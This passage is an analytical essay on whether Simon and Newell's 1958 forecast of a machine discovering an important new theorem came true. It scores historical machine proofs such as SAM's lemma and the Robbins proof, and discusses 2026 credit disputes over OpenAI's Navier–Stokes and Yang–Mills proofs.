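Mathematicians may also honour someone other than whoever produced the result. Gowers imagines that one person gets a model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and another works hard to digest the solution and explain it. He thinks mathematicians will want to give most of the credit to the explainer, and that it will resemble people's gratitude to the author of a beautiful textbook. That may well be a sensible way to reward people, but the explainer would not have discovered the solution.

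### When people dispute the credit

A scorer can set aside responsibility and honour, but priority disputes between people are harder to ignore because they are often about who produced the key content. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

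Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been doing closely related work with Alpöge. He publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it learned about from their unpublished work, and whether private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have contributed. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

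Buckmaster's two suspicions would affect the machine's credit differently. If OpenAI's staff heard of a promising direction and pointed the agents towards it, then people supplied part of the mathematics, much as Winker did for EQP, and the machine was less autonomous, even if nobody behaved badly. If the model instead picked up ideas from Buckmaster's prompts during training, its users might not have known, and the agents' work would look more original than it was. OpenAI says neither happened. The agents' instructions would help to test the first suspicion, and records of the model's training data the second.

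Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Whether or not that is true, it concerns honour and has no bearing on who found the proof.

Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI for the proof they released in November, which needs no outside force, as Terence Tao recounted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The dispute is therefore not simply between people and a machine. If their earlier unpublished work also relied on AI, and that work deserves some credit for the result from OpenAI's model, part of that credit may belong to another company's model.

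The Yang–Mills case involves less suspicion and better evidence. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts examined and accepted it the following month. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

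Relying on earlier work does not in itself count against the machine, since Wiles also relied on a great deal of it. But when a paper leaves out a source, readers tend to assume that the idea came from whoever produced the rest. This leads to unfair honours for a human author, and when the author is a machine, it also makes the machine look more capable than it is. A scorer who relied on OpenAI's paper alone would have overestimated how much of the mathematics was new. Given the experts' finding, some of that credit should go back to people, but the finding does not show that the machine's own part was small.

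## Scoring the forecast with the criteria combined

After judging each word of the 1958 forecast separately, a scorer still has to combine the judgments. Six criteria cover most of the dispute: whether the theorem was new, whether it was important, whether the machine found the statement, whether it found the strategy, whether it did more than check cases, and whether it finished within the ten years. "Strategy" here means the choice of a route to the proof, including any intermediate goals.

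The table uses the Logic Theorist's best result, its short proof of theorem 2.85.

| Criterion | Logic Theorist (1956) | Four colour proof (1976) | Robbins proof (1996) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | No: Whitehead and Russell had already proved the theorem. | Yes: nobody had a valid proof before. | Yes: nobody had a proof before. |
| Important | No: it is an elementary law of logic. | Yes: the problem was famous and hard, and work on it produced methods that people still use. | Partly: able people had failed to solve it, but little else depended on it. |
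| Statement found by the machine | No: it came from *Principia*. | No: Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. | No: Herbert Robbins asked the question in the 1930s. |
| Strategy found by the machine | Yes: the program chose which axioms and theorems to combine. | Partly: people made the plan, but the early runs taught them how to improve it. | Partly: EQP found the derivation, but Winker had supplied its target. |
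| More than case checking | Yes: it was a heuristic search. | No: the published proof used the computer to test a list of configurations. | Yes: it was a heuristic search. |
| Inside the deadline | No: the program found the proof before Simon made the forecast. | No: it came more than eight years late. | No: it came almost 29 years late. |

All three results fall outside the ten years, so they can't show whether the forecast came true on time. Two results from the 1960s are better candidates.

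### The cubic residues proof of 1962

If p is a prime, the remainders left when p divides the cubes 1, 8, 27 and so on are called the cubic residues of p (leaving out 0). For 13 they are 1, 5, 8 and 12. For 97 they include 18, 19 and 20, which are three in a row. Number theorists had known since 1928 that every large enough prime has three consecutive cubic residues, but not which primes were exceptions. Lehmer, Lehmer and colleagues (1962), in *Machine Proof of a Theorem on Cubic Residues*, settled the matter:

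- Exactly thirteen primes have no such triplet, and the largest of them is 283.
- Every other prime has a triplet no higher than 23,532, 23,533 and 23,534.
- For infinitely many primes, this is the first triplet, so nobody can lower the limit.

The difficult primes are those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. For each such prime p, the numbers that p does not divide fall into three classes, 0, 1 and 2, and class 0 contains the cubic residues. Multiplying two numbers adds their classes, with 3 counting as 0 and 4 as 1, so the class of a number depends only on the classes of its prime factors. For example, if 2 and 3 are both in class 0, which happens for infinitely many primes p, then 1, 2 and 3 are a triplet, whatever the classes of 5, 7 and the rest.

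The program assigned classes to 2, 3, 5 and so on, adding another prime only when no triplet on its list settled the case. The last run used 55 primes, which have more than 10²⁶ possible combinations of classes, but the program had to check only about 250,000 partial combinations. It finished in about 40 minutes.

People devised this method, chose the 55 primes and tried seven different limits for the triplets, but they did not know the theorem in advance. At one stage they had proved that the middle number of the triplet never needed to be higher than 24,389, and they thought this limit might be the best possible. They then had the computer look for a combination of classes that needed a triplet that high. The highest needed triplet it found had 23,533 as its middle number, and a final run confirmed that no prime needs a higher one.

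The paper's referee objected that this was "not a machine proof" like those of the theorem-proving programs then under development. Lehmer and colleagues agreed and admitted that they had "aided and abetted the machine", but they still credited it with all three results. They also remarked that the programs the referee had in mind did not seem to be producing any really new theorems.

Judged by the six criteria, the theorem was new and on time. The computer found part of the statement (the list of exceptions and the number 23,533) but not the strategy. Its work was case checking, broadly like that in the four colour proof fourteen years later. The theorem is attractive, but there is no sign that it was important outside a small area of number theory.

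### SAM's lemma

The other candidate came from SAM V, a theorem prover of the kind the referee had wanted, although a person worked alongside it. SAM V was the fifth in a series of "semi-automated mathematics" (SAM) programs from the Applied Logic Corporation in Princeton. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967) describes how the program helped to answer an open question about lattices.

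A lattice is a collection in which some elements lie below others, and any two elements a and b have a join and a meet. The join, a ∨ b, is the lowest element above both, and the meet, a ∧ b, is the highest element below both. For example, a plane, all the lines in it through one point, and that point form a lattice. The point is the lowest element, 0, and the plane is the highest, 1. The join of any two different lines is the plane, and their meet is the point.

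A complement of an element a is an element b whose join with a is 1 and whose meet with a is 0. In the example, any two distinct lines are complements of each other, so complements need not be unique. The example is also modular, which means that if p lies below t, then p ∨ (q ∧ t) = (p ∨ q) ∧ t.

The mathematician Bumcrot studied two elements of a modular lattice, a and b, that each have only one complement, a′ and b′. He proved that if a ∨ b and a ∧ b have complements, then a′ ∧ b′ is a complement of a ∨ b, and a′ ∨ b′ is a complement of a ∧ b. In 1965 he left open whether a ∨ b and a ∧ b could have other complements.

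The user of SAM V typed in axioms and watched on a screen as the program derived formulas from them. The program simplified each new formula, discarded any that became trivial, and ranked the rest by likely usefulness. It also sometimes made a formula more complicated, and kept the result only if a different formula could then simplify it. The user could stop the program at any point, add an axiom, or delete formulas that seemed unproductive.

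Bennett and colleagues had a modest aim at first. They wanted to see whether the user could guide SAM V to the results Bumcrot had already proved, and hoped to attack the open question later. Long before they expected to be ready, the user noticed that the program had derived a formula that answered it. In a tidier form, this is SAM's lemma. If r is a complement of a ∨ b, and s is a complement of a ∧ b, then

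(r ∨ (s ∧ b)) ∧ (r ∨ (s ∧ a)) = r

The first bracket is always a complement of a, and the second is always a complement of b. If a and b have only one complement each, the brackets must be a′ and b′, so any complement r of a ∨ b must be a′ ∧ b′. Therefore a ∨ b has only one complement. The same argument with joins and meets swapped shows that a ∧ b also has only one.

The lemma is easy to prove by hand once somebody has written it down. Call the second bracket y.

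1. Since s ∧ a lies below a ∨ b, the modular rule gives (a ∨ b) ∧ y = (s ∧ a) ∨ (r ∧ (a ∨ b)). The last part is 0, so (a ∨ b) ∧ y = s ∧ a.
2. Since s ∧ b also lies below a ∨ b, its meet with y is the same as its meet with s ∧ a. That is s ∧ (a ∧ b), which is 0.
3. Since r lies below y, the modular rule turns the left-hand side of the lemma into r ∨ ((s ∧ b) ∧ y). By step 2 this is r ∨ 0, or r.

The user had not seen the key steps after what Bennett and colleagues call a reasonable amount of effort. The program found the formula but had no way to detect that it settled Bumcrot's question. The team credited the resulting theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V", after Francis Oglesby, one of its members.

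It is hard to tell how much guidance the program had. The proofs in the 1967 report are later and tidier than the original, and the team steered them with hindsight. In one of them, the user withheld two axioms so that the program would first explore the consequences of the others, and defined the two bracketed expressions, which came from Bumcrot's paper. If the user also supplied those expressions in the original run, the program discovered that their meet is r, which is still the step everyone had missed.

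Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk's *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* says that people used SAM V to construct a proof of an unproven conjecture, which makes the episode sound more deliberate than it was. It also quotes a 1969 paper on SAM that calls the mathematician "an essential factor" in the method.

Later provers could work without a human guide. Netlib (1988), an online library of software, includes a run in which the prover Otter proved SAM's lemma in about 223 seconds, after generating 20,182 formulas and keeping 300. But people had given Otter the lemma to prove, and in 1966 finding the lemma was harder than proving it.

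SAM's lemma was new and met the forecast's deadline, and the program did much more than check cases. The program gets partial credit for the statement, because Bumcrot asked the question but nobody had asked for the lemma, and partial credit for the strategy, because it searched under supervision. The lemma is weakest on importance, because the question had been in print for about a year and the only people known to have worked on it are Bumcrot and SAM's user.

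### Three scoring rules

To combine the criteria, a scorer gives 2 marks for "yes", 1 for "partly" and 0 for "no". The last column shows the minimum that a fairly lenient scorer might demand. Such a scorer would let a person pose the problem, as people did for Andrew Wiles, but would require the theorem to be new and the machine to meet the forecast's deadline.

| Criterion | Logic Theorist | Cubic residues | SAM's lemma | Four colour | Robbins | Minimum |
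| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Important | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Statement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More than case checking | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Deadline | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | |

The strictest rule requires full marks on every criterion. A threshold rule requires only the minimum mark on each. A weighted-sum rule multiplies each mark by a weight and requires the total to reach a pass mark. With equal weights and a pass mark of two thirds, a result needs 8 of the 12 available marks.

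| Case | Full marks on everything | Minimum on each criterion | Equal-weight sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic Theorist | Falls short on four | Fails on novelty, importance and deadline | 4, fails |
| Cubic residues | Falls short on four | Fails on importance, strategy and case checking | 5, fails |
| SAM's lemma | Falls short on three | Fails on importance | 8, passes |
| Four colour | Falls short on four | Fails on case checking and deadline | 5, fails |
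| Robbins | Falls short on four | Fails on deadline | 6, fails |

So the forecast is true under the equal-weight sum, because of a lemma that hardly anyone would call important. If the weight of importance is doubled, the forecast is false. The maximum rises to 14 and the pass mark to 9⅓, while SAM's lemma stays at 8 and the four colour and Robbins proofs reach only 7.

Any sum of the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for failure on another. This is a bad way to read the forecast, though it may be sensible for a prize, where judges want the best entry overall. Simon and Newell predicted a theorem that was both important and new, within ten years, and meeting the deadline doesn't make a theorem more important. The threshold rule fits their wording better, and under that rule the forecast was false in November 1967.

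### Which change reverses the verdict

Under the threshold rule, the forecast comes true on time only if the importance criterion is relaxed, because every candidate from the ten years falls short on importance. Suppose the criterion required only that a specialist had published the question as open, without a record of failed attempts by several able people. SAM's lemma would then meet every minimum, and the forecast would have come true in 1966, about a year before the deadline. Dropping importance altogether would move the date back further, to Wang's mass production of trivial theorems.

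If a scorer ignores the deadline, EQP's proof meets every minimum, so the forecast came true in October 1996. If the scorer also credits the four colour computer with more than case checking, based on the exploratory runs of 1972 to 1975, the date moves back to 1976. If the machine must find at least part of the theorem's statement, neither proof qualifies.

The Robbins result could also fail a stricter standard of importance. Burkhead denied that Robbins was a "toy" problem, but a scorer who gives more weight to its place on the fringe of mathematics must also reject 1996 as the date the forecast came true.

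### Google DeepMind's levels

Feng and colleagues avoid adding unlike things together. Their scale, which they compare to the standard levels for self-driving cars, rates autonomy and significance separately. The autonomy levels are the H, C and A already applied to EQP's proof (primarily human, collaborative and essentially autonomous). The significance levels apply however people or machines produced the result:

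- Level 0, negligible novelty: suitable for an Olympiad contest or as an exercise for doctoral students.
- Level 1, minor novelty: new, but not enough for a professional research paper.
- Level 2, publication grade: good enough for a research journal in good standing.
- Level 3, major advance: of the standard of the five leading general journals of mathematics.
- Level 4, landmark breakthrough: of importance to a whole generation, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

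They gave three of their system's solutions to Erdős problems a rating of A0, a fourth A1, and the paper on eigenweights A2. In March 2026 they knew of no autonomous result close to level 3, but the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July would probably qualify.

The historical cases fit the scale roughly as follows.

| Case | Level | What is arguable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic Theorist, theorem 2.85 | A0 | It could be A1 if the short proof was new to logicians. |
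| Cubic residues | C2 | It could be H2 if the computer's work counts as mere calculation. |
| SAM's lemma | C1 | It could be C2 if answering a published question is enough for a paper. |
| Four colour proof | C4 | It could be H4 for the same reason as cubic residues, and some would say level 3. |
| Robbins proof, October 1996 | C2 | It could be A2 if Winker's result counts as background. |

The placements of the four colour and cubic residues proofs are uncertain because Feng and colleagues describe level H as covering basic calculations and routine proofs "which the human author could have supplied". The computer's work in both cases was routine, but nobody could have supplied it by hand. The scale was made for language models and has no rule for placing a contribution that is both mechanical and indispensable.

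The significance levels also need some judgment. Appel and Haken published their proof of the four color theorem in the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, which is not among the five journals Feng and colleagues list. Taken literally, the journal test would put one of the best-known theorems of the century at level 2. The test makes more sense as a description of a paper's quality than as a rule about where it appeared.

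The width of level 2 is the greatest difficulty for the forecast. Feng and colleagues made it run from very minor to extremely influential work to avoid disputes about the relative merit of human papers. The line between unimportant and important theorems must therefore fall somewhere within it. The cubic residues and Robbins proofs are both at level 2, so the scale can't show whether either was important enough. The scale also doesn't record who found the statement, since a result can be level A when people posed the question.

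### The published verdicts

Colton was willing to call the Robbins theorem important, so his negative verdict in 2002 depended on who had found the statement. He gave three possible reasons for the failure. First, researchers had largely replaced heuristic search with complete methods, which are sure to find a proof eventually but have too many possibilities to search when the problem is hard. Second, mathematicians had shown little interest in theorem provers. Even Padmanabhan, who obtained many new results with Otter, never ran it himself but sent his problems to McCune, who tuned the settings and emailed the proofs back. Third, and Colton thought this was the main reason, the forecast assumed a machine working on its own, while researchers had put far more effort into proving statements than into finding them.

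The first of these reasons came from Simon, who had complained to Colton about the decline of heuristics. (Colton dates the remark to 2002, but Simon died in 2001, so he must have made it earlier.) His complaint is a little hard to reconcile with his satisfaction in 1998, when he told Rapaport that he would make all four predictions again "for the same reasons". By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion and EQP had proved the Robbins conjecture, so he may have been counting successes that came late.

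Others have counted the Robbins proof as fulfilling the forecast, though Acquisition Talk did not. They disagree mostly about the criteria, since nobody disputes who posed the Robbins conjecture or when EQP proved it. Colton required the theorem's statement to come from a machine, and anyone who counts the 1996 proof must waive both that requirement and the deadline.

### Wrong, or only late

A forecast with a date is false if the event hasn't happened by then. Simon and Newell were therefore wrong, unless SAM's lemma counts as important. But a forecaster can be wrong about the timing and right about what will happen, so people who want to learn from old forecasts have good reason to judge the two separately.

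The four colour proof came almost nineteen years after the speech of November 1957, and the Robbins proof almost thirty-nine. So Simon and Newell underestimated the wait by a factor of nearly two if the first counts, and nearly four if only the second does. In the passage that Conversable Economist reprints, Simon based the predictions partly on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". The missed deadline is evidence that he misjudged that speed, or that he expected early progress to continue as the problems got harder.

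Although the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem came nearer to Simon's deadline, EQP's 1996 proof was closer to what he had in mind. He expected the theorem to come from heuristic search, which EQP used, whereas the computer's main job in the four colour proof was an exhaustive check.

A forecast can fairly be called late only after the predicted event has happened. Calling every unfulfilled forecast late would be too generous, because if no date can count against a prediction, it amounts to predicting only that the event will happen someday. For scorers who share Colton's reading, the event in this forecast had not happened by 2002.

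### Whether the standards keep rising

Defenders of AI have long complained that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The history of machine proofs supports this complaint to some extent. In 1962 a referee had no objection to the cubic residues theorem but objected to the type of program. In 1976 people said that the computer had only checked cases. In 1996 a program did search for its proof, but people pointed out that a human had posed the problem and that the problem was on the fringe of the subject. Lehmer and colleagues had anticipated some of this, writing that "perhaps too much is expected of a single program".

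The 1958 forecast already included the main conditions in the words "discover", "important" and "new". A critic who rejects the Logic Theorist's proofs as old is therefore applying the forecast's own standard.

Another answer is that people face the same conditions. This is easy to test, by applying each criterion to human work:

- A person who reproves a known theorem, or proves a new but trivial one, gets little credit for a discovery.
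- A person who checks cases doesn't get credit for the proof either. Nobody lists Laurel Appel among the discoverers of the four colour proof, although she checked its handwritten part.
- A person who reaches a goal that somebody else identified usually shares the credit, as EQP has to share it with Winker.
- A person who proves someone else's conjecture gets full credit for the proof, as Wiles did.

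The complaint is unfair when applied to novelty, importance and case checking, but partly fair when applied to the demand that a machine find its own statement. A critic can defend that demand as a reading of this forecast, but not as a general standard for mathematical achievement. The same is true of a demand that a machine work without any human guidance, since most doctoral students would not meet that standard.

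The 1962 referee's objection instead concerned what the program could do next. When a person proves a good theorem, others reasonably expect that person to prove more, but Lehmer and colleagues' program could prove little beyond theorems about runs of cubic residues. Asking for a general program is therefore reasonable when predicting what machines will soon be able to prove, but a program's lack of generality is no reason to deny it credit for a theorem it has already helped to prove.
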